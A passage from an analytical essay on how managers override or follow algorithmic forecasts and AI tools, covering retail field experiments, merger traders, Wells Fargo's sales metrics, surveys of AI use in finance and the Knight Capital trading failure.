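Merchants always add some variance of their own, $\sigma_\eta^2$. They reduce the total only if they lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low reliably enough that $\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon,\eta) < -\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_\eta^2$. In the experiment, they added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770. A merchant who knows something the software doesn't can therefore still make its forecasts worse if she also makes enough unfounded changes.

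### Changing the forecast or changing the decision

Merchants did worse in an earlier field experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where they could override the tool's decision rather than the forecast behind it. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall. The overrides increased profitability for products in the growth stage, as in the later experiment, but reduced it for mature and declining products.

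The difference in what merchants could change may explain the opposite results. A merchant who raises a forecast tells the algorithm what she knows about demand, and the algorithm still weighs the profit on a sale against the cost of unsold stock. If she overrides the stocking decision, she has to weigh the two herself, and the forecasters at the British retailer had been doing that by guesswork. The mix of products can't be the whole explanation, because 97 per cent of products in the later experiment were established and the merchants still raised profit overall. But the tools and the merchants may have differed too. To settle the question, a company would have to let merchants change the forecast for some randomly chosen products and the stocking decision for the rest.

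Records from another car-parts retailer also suggest that managers override stocking recommendations too often. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, by Jen Choi and three other accounting researchers, reports that managers overrode the model's advice on which parts to stock in about 48 per cent of cases in one product category. In 38 per cent of all cases they probably shouldn't have, so about four in five overrides were probably mistakes. The article still defends managers' discretion because they added value where the model had little historical data or demand was volatile. Together, these findings support discretion for those products but not for the whole range.

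Some of the mistakes had little to do with forecasting. The retailer supplied both its own shops and independent ones, whose owners were careful with cash and suspected that the model was a ploy to sell them more parts. When managers overrode the model, they reduced the stock 7 per cent of the time for company shops and 37 per cent of the time for independent ones, where they often left out parts that would probably have sold. A manager who gives way to a shop owner may understand the forecast, so better software wouldn't change her mind. The researchers suggest that selling on consignment, where the owner pays only for what sells, might remove the pressure.

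### What made Zara's managers follow recommended prices

Zara wanted its country managers to follow its markdown system voluntarily, so they could reject its recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied when managers followed them across seven clearance sales. If the system predicted that a product would sell out before the sale ended, managers followed the recommended price more often, and deviated from it less when they chose a different one. This fits their old rule of thumb, which was to clear the stock. Managers could see stock and sales more easily than revenue, so they accepted the system's advice more often when it helped them clear stock.

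Managers of franchised shops tended to accept slightly more recommendations when they had more prices to set, perhaps to save time. But managers of Zara's own shops departed from the recommendations more often when they were busier, perhaps because following a familiar rule took less effort than considering an unfamiliar price.

Two interventions that drew managers' attention to revenue increased both revenue and their use of the recommended prices. The revenue gain matters more, because managers can also follow a bad system. The interventions also changed what managers were trying to achieve. Much of their earlier resistance had come from disagreement about the goal rather than distrust of the algorithm's calculations.

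### Reactions to a system called AI

Laboratory work on algorithm aversion suggests that people lose confidence in a model after seeing it err. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, examined whether the name of the system also matters. They ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one.

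People generally adjusted in the right direction, lowering forecasts from a system that had forecast too high and raising those from one that had forecast too low. They made larger adjustments when the system was called AI, even if it had performed as well as the traditional model. McKinley and colleagues attribute this to disappointment, since people expect more of AI. At the retailer, planners made smaller changes as the algorithm improved.

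The experiments are better evidence about the label than the field data. The retailer changed its system and the system's name together, so its records don't show whether planners reacted to the word "AI" or to different forecasts. Planners may also have made smaller changes over time partly because they got used to the system, not only because they noticed it improving. A larger correction isn't necessarily an overreaction, either. If a system's forecasts are consistently 20 per cent too high, a planner who takes off 15 per cent does better than one who takes off 5. The label leads to worse forecasts only if planners correct more than the errors justify, for example by treating one bad month as a lasting fault.

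### Written reasons and records of overrides

A record of overrides would help a company tell these cases apart. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* reports that 69 per cent of surveyed companies claimed to record the reason for every change, but none of the four companies the researchers observed collected this information effectively.

*Against Your Better Judgment?* recommends that companies limit overrides, make managers justify them in writing and check the results afterwards. A useful record of an override would contain the software's forecast, the final forecast, the name of the person who changed it, the reason and, later, the actual sales. The manager has to write the reason before she knows the result, and it has to be specific enough to check, such as "Customer X is running a promotion in week 12, and its last one added 300 units" rather than "market intelligence". After a year,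 the company could work out the value added by changes made for each kind of reason and stop making the kinds that don't help.

Fildes and Goodwin want large errors to be reviewed without an atmosphere of blame, but a log with names in it also helps anyone looking for a person to blame. A planner who expects this may write vague reasons or stop overriding forecasts she has good grounds to doubt. The experiments on process accountability give some reason to think that people are more careful when they have to justify a change. However, none of these field studies randomly assigned some managers to give reasons and others not to, so the benefit of written justification in companies is still largely untested.

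Logs can also mislead when a forecast prompts action. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), an interview study of the harms that forecasting can do, describes a marketing team that sees a forecast of low demand and spends months preparing a campaign. If sales then rise, the forecast will look wrong, although it may have been right about sales without the campaign. Many interviewees thought that overriding forecasts usually did more harm than good, and the study suggests recording each change so that companies can compare the original and changed forecasts with the outcome. The log should also include what the company did because of the forecast.

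Software may soon write some of the entries. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that a language-model agent should revise the statistical forecast, choosing from a restricted set of actions and giving evidence for each one. This could solve the problem of missing reasons. A company could test whether the reasons are any good by calculating the agent's forecast value added in the same way as a manager's.

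### Why the findings may not apply to an acquisition

The people in these studies plan demand, stock shops or mark down clothes. They make the same kind of decision hundreds of times and often learn the result within weeks. Petropoulos and colleagues contrast demand forecasters, who get rapid feedback on many products, with analysts of company earnings, who follow fewer companies and see results less often. An executive deciding whether to buy a rival gets even less feedback. She may make two or three such decisions in her career and wait five years to see how one turned out, and she will never learn what would have happened without the purchase.

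Forecast value added is of little use to an executive because she makes too few decisions to compare. She may be better informed than a planner, and she has more time to think about each decision. But she also has more power to have a forecast changed until it supports what she already wants to do, and fewer colleagues who can refuse. Executives sometimes intervene in high-volume forecasting too, as investors alleged happened at the American property company Zillow. In that setting, the company can compare many predictions with the prices it later obtained.

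## Studies of trading rooms and dashboards inside firms

When one company agrees to buy another, the target's share price usually jumps but stays a little below the agreed price, because the deal may still fall through. Merger traders try to judge whether that gap is too wide. In *From dissonance to resonance*, Beunza and Stark (2012) describe how a team of these traders worked at a large New York investment bank, which they call International Securities to hide its identity. The two sociologists visited its trading room more than sixty times between autumn 1999 and spring 2003.

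### Reading rivals' views from a price

Suppose the target's shares trade at $46. They will be worth $50 if the deal closes and will fall to $30 if it fails. If the price is an average of the two, weighted by the chance $p$ that the deal closes, then

$$46 = 50p + 30(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{46-30}{50-30} = 0.8.$$

Traders call this 80 per cent the implied probability. The calculation ignores interest and any discount that buyers want for taking the risk. It also depends on a guess about the share price after a failure. If traders expected the shares to fall only to $40, the same $46 price would imply a 60 per cent chance.

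A trader who puts the chance at 95 per cent values the shares at $49, so she has a reason to buy. She also has a reason to hesitate, because others with money at stake are less confident and may know something she doesn't. Beunza and Stark found that traders used the implied probability to check their own models for mistakes as well as to find bargains.

On the morning of 27 March 2003, the team was analysing Career Education's purchase of Whitman Education, a competing vocational training company. They compared it with earlier deals, using a database that the senior trader, Max, had built up, and placed an order for 10,000 shares soon after the market opened. At noon the gap between the two companies' share prices, adjusted for the terms of the deal, was still about 10 per cent. Max asked whether they were missing something. They searched the news and found no new obstacle, so a colleague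 phoned a broker, who said that nobody else was really hedging the deal. The team concluded that the gap did not reflect the views of rival merger traders, and set out to buy another 10,000 shares. The merger went through that July, and the team earned an annualised return of 17 per cent.

When the traders saw an unexpected number, they searched for more information and then checked whether the number meant what it usually did, which is close to the opposite of automation bias. Unlike Zara's busy country managers, they had a whole morning and a well-informed broker to call.

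### How the check failed at GE–Honeywell

Checking a judgement against those of rivals is useful only if the rivals have looked at different things. In June 2001 the European Commission opposed General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, and the deal collapsed. Honeywell's shares fell by more than 10 per cent. Merger traders together lost more than $2.8 billion, including $6 million at International Securities.

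European regulators had never before blocked a merger that the American authorities had approved. The manager of the trading room said that everyone's database lacked a field for that possibility. Because so many traders had left out the same risk, the gap between the two share prices was narrow, and each firm could take this as confirmation that its model was right. The manager said he had encouraged Max to increase the position from four million to six million.

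The reassurance was false, as a simple example shows. Suppose each of five traders has a 30 per cent chance of overlooking an obstacle to a deal. If they research the deal independently, all five will overlook the obstacle only about 0.2 per cent of the time ($0.3^5$), so their agreement is good evidence. But if they all work from the same precedents and make the same mistakes, all five will overlook it 30 per cent of the time, and their agreement is no better evidence than one trader's opinion.

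Max disliked being influenced so much that he didn't want his desk near the sales staff, who kept insisting deals would go through. Yet whenever he checked the implied probability, he took in the opinions of every rival trading the deal. Unlike the managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model, nobody in this account was imitating others to protect a reputation.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence from the Whitman morning. Beunza and Stark were not in the room when the Honeywell deal failed, so they reconstructed events from prices, press reports and interviews. Max agreed with their explanation after they put it to him. They found that press articles about European opposition surged in late February 2001 while the gap barely moved. Traders may have overlooked the news, as Beunza and Stark believe, but they may also have read it and decided that a first-ever veto was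 unlikely. In that case, they made a defensible bet and lost. The false reassurance also seems to explain only part of the damage. By the manager's own figures, the desk would have lost about $4 million even without it, if the loss grew in line with the position.

The hedge fund Atticus did not share the error. Beunza and Stark cite a newspaper report that it had a strategy of betting against mergers when other traders were most confident in them, and it made 10 per cent on this one.

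### Models and moral restraint

Beunza's fieldwork lasted 16 years in all. In the resulting book, *Taking the Floor* (2019), he warns that managing a bank through models can lead to moral disengagement, in which people stop applying moral standards they would otherwise hold. After the financial crisis, one popular remedy for misconduct was to constrain bankers with more risk-management models. In a summary for the business school IESE, Beunza argues that such models may at worst lead to even more immoral conduct. Santana-Turégano, in *Book Review*, states the thesis more strongly, saying that models have already created this disengagement and that it has transformed the industry.

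The merger desk gives a small example of what he means. When the researchers spoke of "buying a stock", Max winced and said that professionals are long or short, and "you don't 'own it', with the commitment that it implies." That morning the team asked whether Whitman's schools had accreditation and whether a scandal might hit the company, because either problem could have stopped the merger. The published account of the conversation mentions the students only as adults learning to be dentists' assistants.

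This fits Coeckelbergh's thesis that financial technology creates distance, but it doesn't show that the models caused the detachment. Before the late 1980s, merger traders relied less on models and more on rumours from people they knew, and working through personal contacts did not make them more scrupulous. Prosecutors charged one of the best known, Ivan Boesky, with insider trading in 1986, and Beunza and Stark say his case helped push the trade towards public data and models.

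Beunza's book is about one trading room in one bank, and people elsewhere in the firm considered that room "a class act". Its manager mixed traders from different desks so that they would notice the blind spots in each other's models, and Beunza argues that shared norms and personal relationships can prevent moral disengagement. A study of such a well-run room can suggest how managers might prevent moral disengagement, but it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. It also cannot separate the effect of the models from that of the manager, the bonuses or the kind of person who applies for the job. To do that, researchers would need to compare similar rooms that relied on models to different degrees.

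### Surrogation

A risk model could weaken traders' moral restraint if they came to treat its limits as their whole duty. Any trade within the limits would then seem acceptable, even if it harmed the client. Accounting researchers use the term "surrogation" for the wider habit of treating a performance measure as the goal it was meant to represent.

Suppose a bank wants lasting relationships with its customers and measures them by the number of products each customer holds. Customers at one branch hold four products and use all of them, while customers at another hold seven and use three. A manager who has come to treat the measure as the goal will prefer the second branch, even though the first serves the goal better. This substitution, called surrogation, can go unnoticed for years because it does no harm as long as the measure and the goal rank the branches the same way.

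In two experiments, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012, *Lost in translation*) found that managers tend to use measures as substitutes for the strategy behind them, but do so less when their pay depends on several measures of the same strategic aim instead of one. A likely reason is that the measures sometimes move in opposite directions. A bank manager who sees products per customer rise while customers' use of those products falls has to ask which of the two the bank cares about.

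### Wells Fargo's sales figures

Wells Fargo, one of America's largest banks, had a similar goal of selling more products to existing customers, which it called "cross-selling". In 2016 it agreed to pay $185 million to settle investigations after its employees had opened as many as 2.1 million accounts that customers never authorised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. The bank's independent directors then hired a law firm, which conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents for Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017).

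Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail bank, had introduced scorecards that compared each employee's sales with the plan and changed daily. Other reports ranked districts. Staff called the sales targets "50/50 plans" because leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. Some managers made the scorecard their only objective, and a few phoned their branches several times a day to ask about sales.

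The bank tracked several measures, including whether customers put money into their new accounts and how satisfied they said they were. Some employees found ways around each one.

| Measure | What the bank wanted to know | What some employees did |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | Whether customers were bringing it more of their business | Opened accounts that customers had not requested or did not need |
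| Share of new accounts containing a deposit | Whether customers wanted the accounts | Moved a customer's money between accounts, or briefly deposited their own |
| Customer survey scores | Whether service was good | Entered false phone numbers so that the bank could not reach customers who might complain |

Even honest use of a second measure could go wrong. The head of the Arizona region told a district manager to stay just above the required funding rate of 87.5 per cent, reasoning that a branch whose new accounts all contained money was probably missing sales. She had turned a minimum standard into a reason to accept more empty accounts. Using several measures, the remedy in Choi and colleagues' experiments, may help managers keep the goal in mind, but it won't stop misconduct by an employee who already knows the goal and is afraid of losing her job. Employees who admitted misconduct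 usually blamed sales pressure and rarely mentioned incentive pay.

The fake accounts barely changed the headline figure, the average number of products per customer, which was 6.16 in the last quarter of 2013. Consultants recalculated it without the accounts that customers had never funded and got 6.14. When they also left out the accounts that employees might have funded themselves and the credit cards that customers might not have authorised, the average never fell by more than 0.04, or less than 1 per cent, in any quarter. It would therefore have looked healthy without the fake accounts, and nobody could have detected them by watching it.

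The recalculation probably understates how much sales pressure inflated the figure, because it still counts products that customers agreed to under pressure and barely used. The fake accounts also affected the figure's growth, which was central to the bank's sales model, more than its level. Removing them eliminates one quarterly increase in 2012.

The warning signs were clearer in other numbers. The share of new accounts that customers funded fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012. Reported allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. Some of that increase may reflect greater willingness to report, since newspapers began covering the problem in that final quarter.

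Senior executives also learned in 2013 that the bank was dismissing about 1 per cent of retail employees each year for such violations. John Stumpf, the chief executive, took this as good news because he inferred that the other 99 per cent were behaving properly. But the figure counted only the employees the bank had caught, and only for one year. Between January 2011 and March 2016, the bank dismissed about 5,300.

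### Who had lost sight of the goal

Surrogation doesn't describe the branch employees very well, because someone who enters a false phone number knows that she isn't improving customer service. It may describe Stumpf better, since he kept defending the sales goals as good for customers while complaints reached his office.

Tolstedt's reasoning is harder to determine. In 2004 she wrote to Stumpf that a bank that rewarded staff only for daily sales would be "asking for trouble", and that judging cross-selling by one metric would produce low-value, unfunded accounts. She understood the difference between the measure and the goal then, at least. She may have lost sight of it later, or she may have decided that the sales were worth the risk. The directors' report gives some support to the second explanation. A witness recalled that she was "scared to death" of ending a January sales campaign that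 many regional leaders had criticised, in case it hurt the whole year's figures. Better dashboards might have helped her if she had lost sight of the goal, but probably not if she had knowingly accepted the risk.

Regional leaders at Wells Fargo, who knew the problem first-hand, repeatedly told executives that the sales targets were producing accounts nobody wanted. The executives mostly treated these objections as bargaining for an easier target and trusted the sales model instead. This fits poorly with the view that numbers harm people by hiding them, since the executives had been told about the problem directly.

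The bank's reliance on numbers narrowed what it counted as harm. Until well into 2015, many of its executives and control staff believed that the practices had not hurt customers, because they counted only fees and penalties as harm. The consultants later found that only 1.7 per cent of the unfunded accounts had incurred charges that the bank did not reverse. Using a customer's personal details to open an account without her permission wrongs her even if it costs her nothing, but a report on fees would not have shown it.

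The directors who commissioned the investigation had their own conduct to defend. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, objected that their report ignored the board's central role, with minor exceptions. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, and her lawyers rejected the findings (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal*, 2017). The internal emails and account data are more persuasive than the report's judgements about who was to blame. The case also concerns sales targets that people set, not algorithmic forecasts, so it shows what can happen when managers run a business by dashboard, with or without software predictions.

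### A forecast that headquarters can use to ask questions

Giving headquarters its own numbers can also make managers more accountable. The head of a business unit often has reason to skew her forecast. Early in the year she may hide good news to keep a reserve. Later, if she is falling behind, she may forecast a recovery so that headquarters doesn't intervene. Without its own numbers, headquarters may suspect this but have nothing to compare with her forecast.

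*How algorithms and human conversations can remove forecasts’ bias perception* (2021), an FM magazine article by the accounting researchers Lukas Löhlein, Utz Schäffer and Leona Wiegmann, describes two multinationals, one in chemicals and one in information technology, that introduced an algorithmic forecast alongside those of their business units. At the chemical company, a unit that forecast sales of, say, £90 million when the algorithm forecast £100 million now had to justify the difference. Problems came to light earlier, so the company could act on them sooner.

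Neither company let the algorithm replace the units' own forecasts, because local managers knew about recent events and structural changes that the algorithm could not take into account. At the technology company, the central forecasters discussed the outlook with managers across the business and used what they learned in their calculations. Those conversations were essential to convincing senior people that the forecast was neutral. At Wells Fargo, by contrast, senior leaders passed a number down and dismissed the replies.

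The researchers found that people in these companies saw the forecast as neutral, but their article gives no figures for accuracy or bias that would show whether it was. CIMA, a professional body for management accountants, sponsored the research, and its members might welcome the finding that algorithms work best with a good deal of discussion. The two companies that agreed to let researchers in may also have been unusually pleased with their systems.

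Putting the burden of proof on the business unit also has a drawback. A manager who has lost a large customer can easily explain the missing £10 million. One who has only noticed that her customers are taking longer to reply may be just as right, but she has less evidence to show and may give in to the algorithm's figure. Fluent justifications have also become much easier to produce since 2021, because a language model can write one for any number. Headquarters therefore needs justifications to contain the same checkable detail as a good record of overrides.

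The sales history used to make the forecast may be distorted by the behaviour that headquarters wants to expose. Some Wells Fargo employees held back accounts in December to count them towards the January campaign. An algorithm trained on those records would have predicted a surge every January, and a manager who reported her sales honestly would have had to explain why they fell short of the forecast.

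## Surveys of executives and firms

How much executives and firms say they rely on AI varies a good deal depending on who surveys them. The most careful figures come from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervise Britain's banks, insurers and investment firms. They published their fourth survey on AI, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, on 26 October 2026.

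DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) breaks down firms' survey answers by how much they let their AI agents do. Agents are software that can carry out tasks with some independence. Of the 196 firms that replied, 86 per cent used AI. Only 105 completed the full questionnaire, which had detailed questions about agents. Of these, 80 per cent had deployed agents and another 14 per cent planned to within a year.

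| What the agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Act within rules set beforehand | 46% |
| Act, but with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

The shares overlap because a firm can have several kinds of agent. The lowest share, 2 per cent, represents two firms. The most common agents helped with office work and coding. No more than 9 per cent of firms expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year.

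This doesn't mean that people approve nearly every trade or loan, because a trading system that acts within fixed limits may automate thousands of decisions without being an agent. The regulators' 2024 survey counted uses of AI instead of firms. According to The Stack, 55 per cent of those uses involved some automated decision-making and 2 per cent were fully autonomous. The 2026 survey also produced a figure of 2 per cent, but the two figures measure different things, so the match doesn't show that nothing had changed. A bank with 50 uses of AI, one of them fully autonomous, would have a 2 per cent share by the 2024 method, but the 2026 method would count the whole bank.

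The survey was voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon noted when it opened, so firms with something to report may have been more likely to reply. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) says that the results describe only the participants, not the whole sector, and that the rise in AI use from 75 per cent in 2024 should be interpreted cautiously because both the respondents and the questions changed. Even among the 196 participants, the share with agents could be as low as 43 per cent, if none of the 91 firms that skipped the full questionnaire had any, or as high as 86 per cent, if every firm that used AI had them.

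### Responsible for systems they may not understand

Of the firms that completed the full questionnaire, 94 per cent had company-wide AI policies or standards and 84 per cent had a central committee for AI or model risk. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that most firms also had formal lines of accountability, usually leading to business leaders and executive management. The firms were reporting to their own regulators, who already expect named senior managers to answer for AI systems, so a firm with nobody in charge had good reason not to say so.

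For systems they had built themselves, 77 per cent of firms said they relied on deep technical understanding, but only 24 per cent said so for systems from outside suppliers. Outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the systems that firms considered highly material, or most important. For these, according to Legal 500, 81 per cent of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts. An executive may therefore be accountable for a system that nobody in her company can explain.

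It isn't clear whether users' understanding of their AI systems has improved. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported that nearly half of the AI users in the 2024 survey had only a "partial understanding" of their systems, but that figure doesn't separate bought systems from those built in-house.

In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants said that risk teams could no longer trace how a complex model turns inputs into outputs. They suggested that firms test and monitor the results rather than try to understand how the system works. This is reasonable if the checks continue, but DIGIT reports that only around half of firms carried out ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. The rest may be unable to explain a system and also have no record of its mistakes.

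A survey by the research company FT Longitude with the software companies SAS and Microsoft found bleaker results on how banks manage AI. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that only 18 per cent of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries had "fully operational, embedded" governance, and 42 per cent had no defined way to shut down a model that crossed its limits. The 18 per cent figure is compatible with the British 94 per cent, because a bank can have a policy without fully putting it into practice. SAS sells software for managing risk, so reporting a large gap between banks' ambition and control could help it sell its products.

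In the same survey, 63 per cent of respondents said they would accept a model with little or no transparency if it performed better than one they could explain. The choice was hypothetical, so the figure doesn't measure how many banks have made it.

### Trusting AI over one's own judgement

The regulators asked about firms, but in August 2026 Charter, a research and media company that covers work, surveyed about 5,000 individual American office workers at companies with at least 100 staff. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reported that executives were twice as likely as rank-and-file workers to trust AI over themselves. *Axios* (2026), a summary of her article by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, gives the figures.

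| Group | Number surveyed | Trust AI more than their own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | 503 | 32.8% |
| Managers | 1,547 | 34.8% |
| Other employees | 2,952 | 16.3% |

The executives include vice-presidents, owners and founders as well as chief executives and finance directors. If Charter had sampled at random, the true gap between executives and other employees would probably be between 12 and 21 percentage points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain that gap, though it could easily explain the 2-point gap between executives and managers.

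Batchelder (2026) states in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* that everyone in the sample used AI, so the sample excluded by design people who distrust AI enough to avoid it. If a quarter of all executives never used AI, and none of them trusted it over themselves, the share of all executives who trust it over themselves would be about 25 per cent.

Charter attributes the gap to "cognitive offloading", or using technology to save mental effort. Brian Elliott, one of the researchers, argues that executives face pressure to answer many questions at once and that AI lets them seem quick and confident without knowing every detail (reported in the Turkish newspaper Sabah, *Üst düzey yöneticiler yapay zekaya neden kendilerinden daha çok güveniyor?*). His explanation is plausible, but a question about trust doesn't test it.

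Executives may also ask AI about subjects they know less well. A chief executive may be right to trust a chatbot over her own guess about Brazilian customs rules, while a planner who has forecast the same products for ten years has better reason to trust her own judgement. Employees may also be less willing to say that AI has better judgement than they do, because those in the survey worried about losing their jobs and the admission could imply that the company can manage without them. Executives have less to fear from admitting this, and Elliott thinks an AI is extremely unlikely to become a chief executive.

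Sabah also describes the executives as trusting AI more "in critical decisions", which overstates the evidence. ПРАЙМ notes that Charter recorded only stated trust and did not check whether executives followed AI's recommendations when making important decisions.

A survey by TeamViewer, which sells remote-access software, found a similar gap. According to ITPro's *Execs are happy to let AI make decisions for them*, 70 per cent of executives trusted AI to forecast future business scenarios, compared with about half of IT decision-makers. More than 60 per cent of the executives would also let AI make decisions without human oversight, compared with about 40 per cent of the IT group. IT staff may be more cautious because they have seen more failures. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were less willing to use a model after seeing it make mistakes. IT staff may also be cautious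 because they would have to deal with the next failure.

Small changes in a question about trust can produce very different answers. Fair Play Talks reports a survey in which 28 per cent of employees trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3 per cent in Charter's. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes a survey of more than 1,000 American workers in which 97 per cent relied on human judgement first. Resume Now, the CV-writing service that ran this survey, counted advice from colleagues and managers as human judgement and did not require respondents to use AI. Someone who thinks for herself first, then consults a chatbot and believes it when the two disagree, would belong to both the 97 per cent in Resume Now's survey and the 16.3 per cent in Charter's.

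### Confusion over who owns a decision

The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* reports that 37 per cent said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision. This figure comes just after a description of problems at companies that had "deployed or scaled AI at speed", and the article doesn't specify whether it refers to those companies or to all 3,600 respondents. If only half the respondents worked at such companies and only they were asked, the 37 per cent would represent fewer than one in five of the people surveyed.

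It is also unclear how much confusion a respondent needed to have seen to answer yes. One manager might say yes because of a single argument about who should sign off a chatbot's reply to a customer, and another because three departments each believe someone else is supervising a pricing system.

More than half of the respondents said that the AI their teams used could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. This Vanson Bourne figure is not directly comparable with the two British firms that had broadly autonomous agents, because it combines two levels of independence that the regulators reported separately, and 46 per cent of the British firms had agents that acted within rules. Vanson Bourne also included robotic process automation, software that repeats fixed office tasks such as copying an invoice into the accounts. Companies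 have long let such programs run unsupervised.

Help Net Security quotes the head of Avanade, an IT consultancy, complaining that most organisations use AI to improve "a business model that AI should be replacing". Avanade sells AI projects, so it would benefit if readers agreed with him.

Gerut (2026), in *Companies are spending trillions on AI*, reports a survey by Pearl Meyer, which advises companies on executive pay. Only 34 per cent of senior executives found it consistently clear who owned decisions about AI, such as which systems to buy and how much to spend. Having an agreed head of AI does not determine whether a company knows who should answer for a particular order, such as one for 1,135 units that turns out to be too large.

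### What it means to use AI for most decisions

One of the smallest surveys produced the most alarming figures. ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* reports that 62 per cent of UK leaders use AI to make most of their decisions, 46 per cent rely on it more than on colleagues' advice, and 70 per cent second-guess their own judgement when it conflicts with AI's recommendations. Henri's *The Cognitive Outsourcing Problem* identifies the respondents as 200 owners, founders, chief executives and other top executives, whom the market research agency 3Gem surveyed for the software company Confluent.

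"Using AI to make a decision" can mean many different things. Suppose a retail executive makes 20 decisions in a week. She has a chatbot summarise the background to 15 of them, asks it for a recommendation on 4 of those, and changes her mind once. She has used AI for 75 per cent of her decisions, considered its advice on 20 per cent and changed 5 per cent because of it. Meanwhile, her company's stock system has placed 2,000 orders using a demand forecast. If those orders also count as decisions, software made about 99 per cent of the total, and she may not have thought of the stock system as AI.

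Answers to Confluent's other questions suggest that many respondents used the broad meaning. Only 27 per cent used AI for hiring and firing and 25 per cent for managing people, while 47 per cent had used it to decide whether to use AI. The same broad meaning affects the larger surveys. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that nearly 90 per cent of 2,700 decision-makers in a survey commissioned by SAS said that agents played some decision-making role in their organisations. That description could plausibly cover an agent that drafts one slide for a board meeting.

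An executive who second-guesses her forecast because a good model disagrees is using advice as she should, and Confluent's 70 per cent figure is compatible with any weight of advice from 0 to 1. The survey also has no baseline from before chatbots. Deloitte cites a 2023 study by the software company Oracle in which 85 per cent of business leaders regretted or questioned decisions they had made. To provide a comparison, Confluent would have needed to ask how often its respondents second-guess themselves when a colleague disagrees.

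Confluent sells technology that supplies software with data as events happen. In its survey, 91 per cent of leaders said they would feel more confident using AI if it had real-time data, and 67 per cent planned to invest more in data streaming. A sponsor can influence a survey just by choosing the questions and publicising the answers that help it sell, though nothing here shows that anyone falsified the results. With 200 respondents, even a perfectly random sample would put the 62 per cent anywhere from about 55 to 69 per cent, and that margin doesn't account for the sponsor's interest or the vague wording.

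### Whether decisions changed or improved

An executive who reports relying on AI usually can't know what she would have decided without it. She may remember the recommendation as her own idea, or credit the software with a choice she had already made. In the advice experiments, researchers solved this problem by recording participants' first estimates before showing them the forecast. A survey could approximate this by asking what the respondent intended to do in her most recent important decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, what the AI recommended, and what she did. Her memory might still mislead her, but her answers would describe one decision instead of a general attitude.

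To find out whether the decision improved, a company also needs a result and a baseline to compare it with. HTEC's *Finanzdienstleister steigern ihre KI-Investitionen schneller als der Gesamtmarkt* (2026), a technology company's press release, reports that 31 per cent of executives in finance and insurance chose better decisions as the result they most wanted from AI, while 17 per cent chose lower costs. But 29 per cent assessed the returns only after introducing a system. They would have no baseline unless they had kept earlier records for some other reason.

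Executives' reports of declining skill have the same weakness. *Is AI deskilling you?*, in The News International, reports on a June survey by the consultancy BCG of just over 70 top executives worldwide. Half said that critical skills, including judgement, were eroding in their organisations. These executives were mostly assessing other people, and those who have read a lot about AI and deskilling may see it in any weak answer from a junior employee. BCG's David Martin recommends a week without AI every quarter, so that people can prove they still do the job as well. A company could test this properly by randomly choosing planners to forecast without AI that week and comparing their errors with those of colleagues who kept using it.

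## Enforcement records of trading-system failures

Almost all the firms that answered the Bank of England's 2026 survey in full had written AI policies. Enforcement records show that a trading firm can have written procedures, regular reviews and a signed certificate and still have nothing to stop its software from placing ruinous orders. Most of these records are settlements, in which no court has tested the regulator's account.

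### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, explains in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) how the firm lost more than $460 million through 45 minutes of unintended trading.

Knight used a router program to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router had an old function called Power Peg, with a counter that stopped it once it had traded all the shares the customer wanted. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code without checking whether Power Peg would still stop.

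In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check, and nobody noticed the omission.

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Anyone who had read and understood the first one would have had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened.

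When trading began, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg. Without its counter, the program kept sending orders no matter how many shares it had already traded. Knight made about four million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others.

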